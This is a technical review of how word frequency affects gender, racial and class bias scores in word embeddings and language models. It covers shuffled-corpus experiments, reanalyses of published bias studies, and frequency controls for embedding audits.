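In this model, a single group word could cause the whole lean. *Hers* occurs 5,706 times in the corpus, and each of the other 15 group words occurs more than 120,000 times. If *hers* had a *g* of 0.55 and all the others had 0.95, the female average would be exactly 0.90. The bias score gives *hers* the same weight as *she*, which is about 600 times as frequent. Valentini and colleagues do not report results without *hers*, so we cannot tell from the shuffling experiment whether the lean comes from the general difference between male and female words or mainly from *hers*.

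Negative sampling is a known reason for SGNS word vectors to share a direction. Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that the word vectors lie in a narrow cone and that the context vectors point almost the opposite way. At the start of training, all dot products are near zero, so the model gives both real and false neighbours a probability of about one half. With five false neighbours sampled for each real one, pushes away from context vectors outnumber pulls towards them by five to one. The two sets of vectors move apart until the pushes and pulls balance.

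Rare words align less with the shared direction, probably because their neighbours are a small sample. A word with 2,000 neighbours cannot appear near most of a vocabulary of 222,144, and the words it does appear near look like associates. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* shows how many occurrences a word needs to overcome this. The experimenters inserted an artificial word at random places throughout Wikipedia, so that it had no associations, and split it into tokens of decreasing frequency. Tokens with about 19,000 occurrences or fewer had vectors nearly perpendicular to one another, like random vectors, while more frequent tokens pointed in similar directions. The experiment used CBOW instead of SGNS, but the threshold is close to the 10,000 occurrences at which the effect sizes became large in the shuffled Wikipedia.

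Mimno and Thompson found a different arrangement in GloVe, where the vectors for frequent words cluster together and point away from those for rarer words. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) repeated the shuffling design with skip-gram and GloVe on half a billion words of Wikipedia, to study geometry instead of bias scores. The GloVe vectors from shuffled text varied mainly along two or three of their 300 dimensions (an effective number of 2.3, or 11 after scaling the vectors to length one). Quigley suggests that the vectors lie along a curve in order of frequency, but has not yet checked this by plotting them.

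Such a curve would explain why the lean changes direction in GloVe. For example, a rare word might lie at 20° on an arc, *she* at 65°, *he* at 75° and a very common word at 80°. The common word has a cosine of 0.996 with *he* and 0.966 with *she*, so it leans male by 0.03. The rare word has a cosine of 0.57 with *he* and 0.71 with *she*, so it leans female by 0.13. Each word leans towards whichever of *he* and *she* is closer to it in frequency.

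This is close to the line of vectors that the frequency account predicts for GloVe without additive terms. The additive terms in the published version could absorb the frequencies completely, but the vectors trained on shuffled text suggest that they do not do so in practice.

### Does setting α to 1 remove the effect?

The researchers trained GloVe, SGNS and FastText on shuffled text, using 78 combinations of settings in total. For all three methods, they varied the window (2, 5 or 10 words) and whether they added each word's context vector to its word vector, which gives 6 combinations for GloVe. For SGNS and FastText, they also varied the smoothing exponent α (0.75 or 1) and the number of false neighbours (1, 5 or 15), which gives 36 combinations each.

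To measure the influence of frequency, they sorted words into frequency groups and computed the mean cosine of 500 random pairs for every combination of two groups. They then calculated how far these means typically deviated from the overall mean. This deviation would be close to zero if frequency had no influence, as it was when they shuffled the cosines among the pairs as a control. With the actual cosines, it was well above that in all 78 settings. In a regression on the settings, the coefficient for α = 1 was zero to two decimal places.

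This result shows that the cosine effect has a cause other than the frequency-ratios property. It does not refute Williams and Heidenreich, even though the SGNS version of their property vanishes at α = 1, because the property concerns differences between context vectors. Exact SGNS word vectors carry no frequency ratio whether α is 0.75 or 1. Adding the context vectors should bring the ratio back when α is 0.75, but it did not significantly change how strongly cosines depend on frequency, which is further evidence of a different cause. It did make Euclidean distances depend more on frequency in all three methods.

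Training could be the cause, but Williams and Heidenreich leave its analysis to future work. One possibility is that training stops before rare words reach the vectors an exact fit would give them. This is less likely because the effect grew with more passes through the shuffled text. After the first pass of SGNS training, rare words had fairly high cosines with one another. By the last pass, those cosines had fallen and frequency had become the main source of variation among the vectors.

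The researchers attribute the early similarity to rare words having probably moved little from their starting values. But random starting vectors with 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so words that stayed near them would have cosines close to zero. The early push that Mimno and Thompson describe seems a better explanation. Starting vectors are short, so even a few updates can turn them towards the shared direction. Later passes would then fit each rare word to the words that happened to appear near it, which would move the rare words apart. This process depends little on α.

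This explanation is an inference, but a simple experiment could test it. If the program reshuffled the text before each pass, rare words would have new neighbours every time, and their accidental associations would average out. Frequency should then affect their cosines less.

The effect of the number of false neighbours is harder to explain this way. With α = 1 and one false neighbour, the SGNS target in a text without associations is log 1 = 0 for every pair, so there is little to make the vectors share a direction. Mimno and Thompson found that the shared direction becomes stronger as the number of false neighbours rises from 1 to 15, but the regression showed no significant effect of that number.

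The regression may be too crude to detect real differences between settings. It estimates a separate effect for each setting and does not test combinations, such as one false neighbour together with α = 1. It also has 144 observations for the 72 SGNS and FastText settings, and the paper does not explain why. If the other 72 are the control values, which are near zero whatever the settings, they would make any real differences harder to detect.

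### Making *he* rarer

Shuffling removes associations and keeps frequencies, whereas the researchers' other experiment was meant to keep the associations and change the frequency of one word, *he*. They measured each word's bias using only *she* and *he*, and randomly deleted sentences containing *he* until it occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times instead of 11.8 million. *She* lost only about 7% of its occurrences, so *he* went from 3.3 times as frequent as *she* to about 330 times rarer at the lowest count.

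The scored words came from the Glasgow Norms, a list of about 5,500 English words that people have rated from feminine to masculine. The researchers removed words with several meanings and words whose frequency changed too much between corpora, which left 4,384.

| Method | Frequent words, as *he* becomes rarer | Less frequent words, as *he* becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | Move towards *she* | Hardly move |
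| FastText | Move towards *she* | Move towards *she* |
| GloVe | Move towards *she* | Move towards *he* |

In FastText, words in every frequency group scored as female on average once *he* was rare enough. We could then learn little about a word from its high female score.

GloVe's scores changed the most. Words with at least 100,000 occurrences moved towards *she*, and words with fewer than 10,000 moved towards *he*. *War* and *battle*, which people rate as masculine, came to score as female, and so did the neutral words *new* and *art*. With *he* at its rarest, all four could score as more female than *hostess*. *Lioness* moved towards *he* and could score as more male than *wrestler*. Words that are gendered by definition, such as *daughter* and *grandpa*, shifted in the same way as words that are gendered only by stereotype, such as *beauty*.

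Deleting sentences with *she* instead reversed the pattern in GloVe, so frequent words moved towards *he* and rare words towards *she*. Frequent words in SGNS also moved as expected. The FastText results did not match expectations, and the researchers have no explanation. Spelling might play a part, because when *he* is rare, its FastText vector depends more on letter sequences it shares with words such as *the* and *she*. Nobody has tested whether this matters.

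The effect also appears in comparisons other than gender. The researchers scored 4,641 words for bias between *african* and *european*, and 4,617 between *rich* and *poor*. They varied the number of occurrences of *european* and *poor* from 10,000 to a million, duplicating sentences where they needed more. The bias scores of each frequency group shifted much as they had in the gender experiment.

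The most dramatic changes in sign occur only when one group word is much more frequent than the other. The first step of the experiment is more informative for ordinary audits. With *he* at a million occurrences, *she* is 3.4 times as frequent, which almost exactly reverses the original ratio, so the change in score from the original corpus shows the effect of that reversal. The researchers plot this step but mainly discuss the larger changes.

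They describe the underlying distribution of co-occurrences as constant, which is fair for *he*, whose remaining sentences are a random sample of the originals, but less accurate for the scored words. Deleting nearly every sentence with *he* also removes many occurrences of *his* and *him*, and leaves *wrestler* mostly in sentences without *he*. Its contexts become less male, so some of its movement towards *she* could correctly reflect the changed text. Replacing *he* with a new token, as *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* does with other words, would keep the deleted sentences. This objection does not explain why rare words moved towards *he* in GloVe.

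Making *he* rarer also makes its vector noisier. Like the artificial word with no associations, *he* appears in all sorts of sentences, and 10,000 occurrences may be too few to estimate its direction accurately. Noise lowers the cosine between *he* and most words, which moves those words' scores towards *she*, so it can cause a systematic shift as well as random scatter.

The scatter matters most for individual words. The researchers made one corpus for each frequency, so we don't know how much the score of *art* would change with a different random selection of sentences. The averages over many words are more reliable, but they all depend on the same vector for *he*. Comparing only the scored words does not reveal errors in that vector, but repeating the deletion and training several times would.

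### Does vector length predict the right direction?

According to the vector-length argument, if a word has the same positive dot product with two group words, it has a higher cosine with the one whose vector is shorter. In shuffled text, SGNS words tend to have higher cosines with the male group words, which are more frequent. The argument is consistent with this result only if frequent group words have shorter vectors.

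The length argument explains the GloVe results less easily, because frequent and rare words lean in opposite directions there, while a difference in length pushes all words with positive dot products the same way. The results do not rule the argument out, though. Rare words could still lean towards *she* if their dot products with the group words were negative, and Mimno and Thompson found negative dot products between frequent and rare words in GloVe.

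There is better evidence that vector length is not the whole explanation. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* scaled all vectors from shuffled text to length one and found that the two directions with the most variation still separated words by frequency, so frequency affects the angles between words directly. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, the tokens with no associations all had a length of about 2.5, whatever their frequency. If that also held for SGNS on shuffled text, the group words would have equal lengths and the vector-length argument would predict no lean.

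*Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* found that among tokens with the same contexts, rarer ones have shorter vectors. A shorter *he* would have higher cosines and be closer to the scored words, but in the experiment with *he*, the frequent words moved away from it.

The idealised SGNS formula for length predicts the opposite, because a word's vector gets longer as the word becomes rarer, provided its share of its own neighbours stays the same. Deleting whole sentences leaves that share roughly unchanged for *he*, because the remaining sentences repeat the word as often as before. Making *he* about 1,200 times rarer therefore adds log 1,200 = 7.1 to λ times its squared length. *He* should get a longer vector and lower cosines, which fits the movement of frequent words towards *she*. The researchers do not report the length of *he* in any of the corpora, so it is unclear which prediction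 is correct for SGNS.

### How much of a real score comes from frequency?

The shuffled corpora show that word frequencies alone can give an embedding a pattern of gender bias, but not how much of a real word's score comes from frequency. In shuffled text, equally common words have the same expected score, so frequency alone would not explain a difference in score between *nurse* and another equally common word.

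Subtracting a word's shuffled score from its real score isolates association only if association and the effect that survives shuffling simply add up. Quigley's results give reason to doubt that they do. For several geometric properties, Quigley measured how far an embedding differs from a random cloud of points with the same overall spread, and then how much of that difference remains after training on shuffled text. The results ranged from −87% to 129%, which would make little sense as shares of a whole.

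Embeddings of shuffled and real text can have similar values on a measure for different reasons, and the same could be true of bias scores. For skip-gram, shuffled text reproduced 91% of the unusual overlap between the neighbourhoods of nearby words, but the overlap came from a different arrangement, in which a few words were neighbours of a great many others. These words had up to about 900 links in a sample of 2,000 words, compared with at most 74 in the embedding of real text.

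Associations between words, rather than their frequencies, must determine most of the local arrangement, including which words are close neighbours. Around a typical word, the skip-gram vectors from real text spread out as if they had 27 dimensions, compared with 61 for the matching random cloud. After shuffling, only 13% of that gap remained, and the corresponding gap in GloVe disappeared.

Another approach is to control for frequency in real text. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender associations of about 40,000 English words in 12 models, including both static embeddings and generative models. More abstract words leaned more towards men, though for single words the average correlation between male association and concreteness was weak (−0.085). The correlation barely changed when they controlled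 for word frequency (−0.091), and the relationship also held within each fifth of the words when ranked by frequency. For phrases, however, the frequency, length and part of speech of the component words accounted for about half of the relationship.

Many embeddings have dominant directions, like the shared direction in SGNS, that affect cosines. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after a transformation that centres the vectors and makes them vary equally in all directions. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell. The transformation acts on dominant directions whatever their origin, so the changes cannot be attributed to frequency alone. Training the same models on shuffled text and comparing their dominant directions with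 those of the originals would show how much frequency contributes.

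## Have published findings of social bias turned out to be frequency effects?

The clearest case is *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022), which measured anti-Black bias in tweets from American metropolitan areas and compared it with five indicators of racial animus. The bias scores correlated with all five, but none of the correlations was statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how often Black names occurred in the tweets.

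### Black names on Twitter

The team took a random sample of Twitter posts from 2010 to 2014 and used coordinates or the location in users' profiles to assign each post to a metropolitan area. After removing retweets, they had 1.12 billion tweets from 214 areas, with at least 500,000 from each. Because 500,000 tweets is little text for training an embedding from scratch, they first trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets, drawn equally from every area. For each area, they then continued training this model on 500,000 local tweets and ran a WEAT on the updated vectors. They did all this five times and averaged the scores.

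The names and the pleasant and unpleasant words came from the original WEAT study. An area's score is the sum of how much closer each pleasant word lies to White names than to Black names, minus the same sum for the unpleasant words. A higher score means more anti-Black bias.

Two of the five indicators come from Project Implicit, a website where visitors take the Implicit Association Test. They are the visitors' average test score (implicit bias) and how much more warmly they said they felt towards White than Black Americans (explicit bias). Two more, racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action, come from White respondents to a national election survey. The fifth, residential segregation, is the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread.

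A coefficient of 0.23 in the table means that, with the controls held constant, an area whose WEAT score is one standard deviation higher scores 0.23 standard deviations higher on the indicator. The standard controls are poverty, population, population density, education, the rural share of households and region.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
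|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All the coefficients are statistically significant with no controls or with the standard controls. Controlling only for the Black share of the population leaves just the coefficients for implicit and explicit bias significant, and controlling for the Black share of names leaves none significant.

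Three of the five correlations are negative, which is odd for a measure of prejudice. Areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias in their tweets, according to the WEAT. This may be because the indicators cover different people, a possibility van Loon and colleagues do not discuss. The Project Implicit averages include Black visitors. If these visitors show less anti-Black bias, the averages will be higher where few Black people live. The survey measures cover only white respondents, whose resentment may be higher where more Black people live. A WEAT score that mostly reflected how few Black people live in an area would then correlate positively with the Project Implicit averages and negatively with the survey measures.

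Controlling for name frequency in a regression splits each correlation exactly into a part that remains and a part that runs through name frequency. For implicit bias, 0.23 = 0.06 + 0.17, so name frequency accounts for about three quarters of the correlation. For segregation, −0.19 = −0.12 − 0.07, so it accounts for little more than a third. The remaining −0.12 is as large as the coefficient with the standard controls, which did count as significant. So van Loon and colleagues overstate the result when they write that name frequency explains every correlation. With 214 areas, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 0.07, so the remaining 0.10 for explicit bias is compatible with anything from about −0.04 to 0.24.

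Under this explanation, rare names should end up closer to unpleasant words, because people use negative words less often than positive ones and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. Black names are rare on Twitter in places where few Black people live, so the WEAT score rises there even if nobody there writes about Black people more negatively.

The simplified model of shuffled text from the previous section shows what this requires. In that model, the cosine between two words is the product of their alignments *g* with a direction that all words share. The WEAT score per word is then

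$$(\bar g_{\text{pleasant}}-\bar g_{\text{unpleasant}})\,(\bar g_{\text{White}}-\bar g_{\text{Black}}).$$

Suppose the averages are 0.8 for pleasant words, 0.7 for unpleasant words and 0.6 for White names. If Black names average 0.5, the score is 0.01. In an area where Black names are rarer and average 0.3, the score triples to 0.03. If pleasant and unpleasant words had the same average, the score would be zero however rare Black names were.

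Van Loon and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, for example by shuffling the tweets, and name frequency could matter in other ways. A name that hardly occurs in an area's 500,000 tweets stays near its position in the shared model, while further training moves the vectors of common words. People may also write about Black people differently in areas where few of them live, perhaps mostly in connection with celebrities or crime, and controlling for name frequency would then remove part of a real difference. However, controlling for the Black share of names reduces four of the five coefficients more than controlling for the Black share of the population does, which suggests that the text itself matters and not only who lives in the area.

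The control is equivalent to a frequency ratio, because if Black names occur *r* times as often as White names, their share of all the names is *r*/(1 + *r*). But Black names are also rare in areas where the ratio is low, so the study cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of that rarity. The study also compares places, so it doesn't show that the original WEAT result for names, which came from one very large collection of web text, was a frequency effect.

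### Do the most common words lean male?

A second finding is harder to judge. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, scored the vocabularies of two public embeddings of web text, GloVe from 2014 and FastText from 2017. They took each word's mean cosine with eight female words minus its mean cosine with eight male words, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of all 16 cosines. Their cumulative counts give these percentages of male-leaning words at different frequency ranks:

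| Frequency rank | GloVe | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 93% | 83% |
| 101–1,000 | 76% | 63% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 64% | 57% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 54% | 56% |

Caliskan and colleagues interpret the male majority among common words as a "masculine default", meaning that online English treats men as the standard. But Valentini and colleagues used the same 16 group words and found that frequent words still leaned male after shuffling the words in Wikipedia. In GloVe, rare words leaned female. A decline like the one in the GloVe column can therefore arise without any associations in the text.

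Caliskan and colleagues suggest that the representation of women improved between 2014 and 2017, but the two embeddings also differ in training method, which could account for the difference. Beyond rank 10,000, the newer embedding has slightly more male-leaning words than the older one.

Most of the male leans among GloVe's 100 most common words are small, and only 15 of the 93 have an effect size above 0.5 in magnitude. The rare group word *hers* could produce effects of this size, as it could in the shuffled text. Suppose a common word has the same cosine with the other 15 group words and a lower one with *hers*. The female mean is then lower than the male mean by an eighth of that gap, and the standard deviation of the 16 cosines is a quarter of the gap, so the effect size is −0.5 however small the gap is. Real cosines also vary among the other 15 words, which would weaken the effect.

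Frequency could influence the grammatical findings too. In GloVe, the 1,000 most frequent words that lean female with an effect size of at least 0.5 include 113 adjectives, while the corresponding male list includes 66. Caliskan and colleagues relate this to the idea that writers treat women as the exception and so describe them more. But common words lean male, so the male list reaches 1,000 words sooner. Interpolation from the published counts suggests that it ends at about frequency rank 4,000 and the female list at about rank 8,000. The male list therefore has a larger share of very common words, which include more pronouns and numbers and leave less room for adjectives.

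The topics of the two lists are harder to explain by frequency. The strongly male-leaning words included groups of words about sports, war, engineering and religion, while the female-leaning words included groups about beauty, cooking and sexual content. If only frequency affected the scores, equally common words would have the same expected score, so frequency could produce this split only if words about the male-leaning topics differed in frequency from words about the female-leaning ones.

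Caliskan and colleagues chose 965 words closely associated with large technology companies and found that about 62% leaned male. In GloVe, half of the 965 words leaned male with an effect size of at least 0.2, and 24% leaned female by as much. The shares are nearly the same among the 10,000 most frequent words of any kind, at 50% and 23%. If the technology words are about as common as those, GloVe gives no evidence that they are especially male. FastText does give such evidence, since 19% of the technology words leaned strongly male in it and 9% strongly female, compared with 9% and 7% of the 10,000 most frequent words.

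In one case, frequency cannot explain the reported bias and may partly hide it. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender scores of nearly 20,000 words with people's ratings of their pleasantness and found that pleasant words leaned slightly female, with a correlation of 0.07 in GloVe and 0.14 in FastText. More frequent words tend to be more pleasant (a correlation of 0.23) and to lean male, so frequency alone should make pleasant words lean male. The weaker correlation in GloVe fits this, since frequency and male lean are more closely linked there.

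A study described in Scientific American found evidence that men are treated as the "default humans". Words for describing people, such as *extrovert*, were closer to words for men than to words for women. Words for men are also more frequent, which could push a cosine comparison in the same direction.

Texts mention men more often than women. Valentini and colleagues call this disparity a bias in its own right, which researchers can measure by counting words, without an embedding. Showing that common words have male *associations* requires evidence beyond frequency. The PMI-based score leans slightly male at every frequency, so it gives little support to the claim that the lean grows with frequency, though this score does not capture second-order association.

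### Occupations and a century of stereotypes

The link between gender scores and employment is much stronger evidence that embeddings record something about society. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared the gender scores of occupation words in the Google News vectors with US census data. Women's share of the workforce accounted for 49.9% of the variation in the scores, a correlation of about 0.71. For professional occupations, such as *nurse*, *engineer* and *judge*, it accounted for 59.5%.

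The scores also reflected stereotypes beyond the employment figures. Garg and colleagues compared them with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. Occupations rated as more female than women's share of the job would predict also tended to have more female embedding scores than that share would predict, and the two sets of departures correlated at 0.81.

The article's main text reports no control for word frequency. Its measure compares distances between vectors of length one and usually agrees closely with cosine scores, so frequency can affect it. But as with the occupations in the original WEAT study, frequency could produce the correlation only if the frequencies of job names tracked women's share of the jobs. The PMI-based score, which barely depends on frequency in shuffled text, tracked women's share of occupations about as well as embeddings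 did. Two such different measures would be unlikely to match the census this well if frequency caused the correlation.

The historical results could more easily be frequency effects. Garg and colleagues used a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on American books and other texts. Women's share of an occupation predicted its score in every decade, accounting for at least 12.3% of the variation, though it predicted scores less well than in Google News. Occupations with equal numbers of women and men lay closer to the male words in every decade, while in Google News they showed almost no male lean.

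Garg and colleagues call the constant lean an additional bias against women, but it could also arise because the male group words are more frequent, which can shift the scores of many occupations in one direction. Frequency could also explain why the average score moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered the occupations. A 2012 study by Twenge and colleagues, cited by Valentini and colleagues, found that the use of male and female pronouns in US books reflected women's status over the century. If female pronouns became relatively more common as women's employment rose, the average score could have followed employment without any change in how books described individual jobs. The correlations within each decade do not have this problem, because the pronoun frequencies are the same for all occupations in an embedding.

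The results for Asian Americans raise a problem like the one on Twitter. Garg and colleagues represented the group by 20 surnames, most of them Chinese. In 1910, the adjectives closest to these names, relative to White surnames, included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *hateful*. By 1990, they included *sensitive*, *passive* and *complacent*. Attitudes changed over this period, but the Asian American population also grew, and the surnames probably became more common in print. If rare names lie closer to negative words, part of the improvement could come from frequency, an explanation Garg and colleagues do not consider.

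One of their checks is harder to explain as a frequency effect. In 1933 and 1969, psychologists asked Princeton students which traits they associated with Chinese people. Changes in the students' answers accounted for 47% of the variation in how the same adjectives' embedding bias scores changed. More frequent surnames alone would not make each adjective's score change in line with the surveys, unless the adjectives' own frequencies happened to change in the same pattern. However, the check used few adjectives, and the result had a p-value of 0.014.

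### Rare names in language models

In language models such as BERT, frequency has another way to matter, because these models split many rare words into pieces, while most common words stay whole. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in four models. On Wikipedia, the typical White male name occurred 28,455 times and the typical Black female name 1,566 times. BERT kept 62% of White male names whole but only 8% of Black female names. (GPT-2 is an exception in their results, with 54% for each.)

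They then measured whether a name's frequency was related to its bias. The race tests used non-white names and two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, while the gender tests used female names. Positive numbers mean more frequent names were more pleasant in the race tests or less stereotypically female in the gender tests.

| Test | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, 25-word lists | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
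| Pleasantness, 8-word lists | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Career or family | −0.553 | 0.065 | 0.063 | −0.333 |
| Mathematics or art | −0.311 | 0.139 | 0.094 | −0.199 |
| Science or art | −0.304 | 0.244 | −0.080 | 0.164 |

Wolfe and Caliskan emphasise a correlation of 0.492 in BERT, which means that rarer minority names were more closely associated with unpleasant words. The correlation disappears with the shorter word lists. BERT has the opposite pattern in the gender tests, where common female names are more stereotyped. The four models do not agree on any of the five tests, so the results do not support a general rule that rare names show more bias.

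These correlations compare names within the non-white or the female group, so they provide evidence about rarity itself but little about frequency ratios between groups. The race tests also combine Asian, Black and Hispanic names, whose typical frequencies differ widely, so some of the BERT correlation could reflect differences between these groups.

A firmer result is that the vectors of rare names change less from one sentence to another. Wolfe and Caliskan found this by putting every name into the same 1,000 sentences. The correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors across sentences ranged from −0.52 to −0.76 in the models and layers they reported. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned too much from the few contexts in which they had seen the rare names. As evidence, they reported that rare names moved further from their initial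 vectors as the models processed them. But Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, disclosed an error in the code for that measurement, and the corrected code showed no significant relation to frequency. The vectors of rare names still vary less with context, but the main evidence that overfitting explains this no longer holds.

A first name can be frequent because news articles mention one person constantly, and its associations may then reflect that person more than a social group. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that models tie some first names to famous people. The models' continuations of "Donald is a" differed substantially from those for other names.

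Frequency also affects cosines in BERT. Wolfe and Caliskan cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that BERT's cosines understate how similar people judge frequent words to be. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* found that in static embeddings, pairs of frequent words have the highest average cosines. These results are compatible because the first compares cosines with human judgments, while the second compares them with the cosines of other word pairs. But a correction that lowers the cosines of frequent words might help with GloVe and could make BERT's estimates worse.

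Recent work gives only indirect evidence about frequency in current models, apart from the slight male lean of abstract words, which persisted when Guilbeault and Desikan controlled for frequency. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and tested whether a pronoun could change the gender association of a profession. In sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"), the vector for the profession often stayed on the male side. The model learned stereotypical pairings of pronoun and profession much better than the opposite ones, and job titles that can refer to either gender defaulted to male.

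The profession is the same word in the "he" and "she" sentences, so its frequency cannot explain a difference between them. Rarity could still make some profession words less responsive to the pronoun, as it made some names less responsive to their sentences in Wolfe and Caliskan's experiment. Klein and colleagues train their own model, so they could test this by replacing most occurrences of some profession words with new tokens before training, then checking whether the pronoun has less effect on those words.

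## How should an audit of embedding bias deal with frequency?

An audit can ask how often a text mentions each group, or what the text associates with a group when it does mention it. Raw co-occurrence counts mix the two. If *A* is the set of female words, *B* the set of male words and *x* a scored word, then

$$\frac{F_{A,x}}{F_{B,x}}=\frac{f_A}{f_B}\times\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares how often the two groups are mentioned, and the second compares how strongly the word is associated with each group. For example, *nurse* was associated 3.7 times as strongly with female words as with male ones in the 2014 Wikipedia text. With the group frequencies of the 2021 text, the same association would put *nurse* near female words only about 1.3 times as often as near male ones, because female words are rarer.

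A publisher who wants to know whether its textbooks neglect women needs the first factor, which can be calculated from word counts alone. A study of stereotypes needs the second factor, which cosine scores are meant to measure, but frequency can distort those scores.

The available remedies differ in what the auditor must have. Many public embeddings come without their training text, which rules out half of them.

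| Control | Needs the training text | Needs new training |
|---|---|---|
| Group words matched on frequency | Only word counts | No |
| Balanced resampling | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffled-corpus baseline | Yes | Yes, several times |
| PMI-based score | Yes | No |
| RIPA | No | No |
| Removing frequency-related directions | No | No |

### Matching the group words or the text

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* suggests choosing sets of group words whose average frequencies are similar. In the 2021 Wikipedia counts, *daughter*, *sister* and *girl* occur 615,000 times in total, and *brother*, *male* and *boy* 593,000 times. Each word also has a partner of similar frequency in the other set, so frequency should shift both sets' average cosines about equally.

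This match replaces the difference in frequency with a difference in subject matter, since one set now has two family words and the other has one. It also leaves out the pronouns, which account for 86% of the occurrences of female words and 94% of those of male words. Equally common words can still have vectors of different lengths, as *black* and *dimensions* did in the physics abstracts.

The choice of average also matters when an audit matches groups of words by frequency. The simple bias score weights every group word equally, so one very common word can't offset several rare ones in the score, though it can in a plain average of frequencies. Averaging the logarithms of the frequencies, or matching word by word, avoids this problem.

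The same paper also suggests duplicating documents at random before training until the two groups are equally frequent. In its experiments, duplicating sentences with *poor* until the word occurred a million times, about six times as often as before, also made *rich* 26% more frequent, because some sentences contain both. The researchers warn that balancing all the frequencies at once is hard when there are many group words. Duplication also adds no new contexts, so a rare word's vector still depends on the same few sentences.

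Replacing words, as in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, is a cleaner option. An auditor could replace a random 70% of the occurrences of *he* with a meaningless token, which would make *he* about as frequent as *she* without removing any sentences. This also works for long lists because each word can be treated separately, though every word has to be reduced to the frequency of the rarest.

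### A baseline from shuffled text

It is safer to train on many shuffled versions of the text and check whether a word's real score lies outside the range of its shuffled scores than to subtract a shuffled score from the real one. Subtraction is unreliable because the effects of frequency and association may not simply add up. With 39 shuffled versions, a score from text without associations would fall outside the range of the others 5% of the time, compared with a third of the time for the five versions that Valentini and colleagues used. A score outside the range is evidence of association, but its distance from the range does not measure the association's strength.

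The drawback is computing time. On a four-core desktop, GloVe took about 30 minutes per pass through the data and needed 100 passes, so five shuffled versions would take more than ten days. Faster machines and smaller corpora shorten this time.

### Counting instead of training

The PMI-based score, the logarithm of $P(x\mid A)/P(x\mid B)$, measures the association factor directly. It also has a significance test, which Valentini, Rosati and colleagues developed further in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023), building on their 2021 version.

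The test relies on an approximation. A scored word makes up a tiny part of the words near either group, so its share is almost equal to its odds, the number of neighbours that are *x* divided by the number that are not. The score is therefore close to the logarithm of an odds ratio, which has a standard error that statisticians have long known how to estimate. It depends almost entirely on the two smallest counts, and the 95% confidence interval is

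$$\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{F_{A,x}}+\frac{1}{F_{B,x}}}.$$

If the interval excludes zero, the bias is statistically significant at the 5% level. An auditor who tests many words must also correct for the resulting false positives. Valentini and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold when more words are tested.

The usual test for a single word's cosine score instead reshuffles the *group* words between the two sets and counts how often the score comes out at least as large in either direction. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* applied both tests to androgynous first names on Wikipedia. Only one name had a significant SGNS score, even at the 10% level, while most had significant PMI-based scores. The paper explains that the tests measure different kinds of uncertainty. Reshuffling shows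 whether the result depends on the choice of group words, and the odds-ratio test shows whether small counts could have produced it by chance.

The reshuffling test can't produce a small p-value when the word lists are very short. Six words can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. The original division and the one that swaps the two groups always count toward the p-value, so it can't fall below 0.10. With one word per group, the p-value is always 1.

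The PMI-based score has several costs of its own:

- **Rare words.** In the 2021 Wikipedia text, a word needs about 320 occurrences before a 1.5-fold difference between the groups has an even chance of reaching significance. About half the vocabulary is rarer than that.
- **Zero counts.** To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, Valentini and colleagues add a small number to the counts, 0.01 in their shuffling study. If a word occurs five times near male words and never near female ones, the score is hugely male. The standard error is about 10, so the score means nothing, but a ranking by score alone would put this word near the top.
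- **Clustered text.** The formula treats every co-occurrence as a separate observation. One article about a nurse may contain dozens of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. Resampling whole documents would give a more honest interval. (This objection is an inference from the formula.)
- **Pooled group words.** The score adds up the neighbours of all the words in a set, so on Wikipedia it mostly describes the pronouns.

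The most serious drawback is that the score misses second-order association. In a corpus of film and television subtitles, *evil* appears relatively more often near male words, yet its embedding score is female. This could be because *evil* is similar to words that appear near female words, but frequency could also explain it, and the embedding score doesn't show which.

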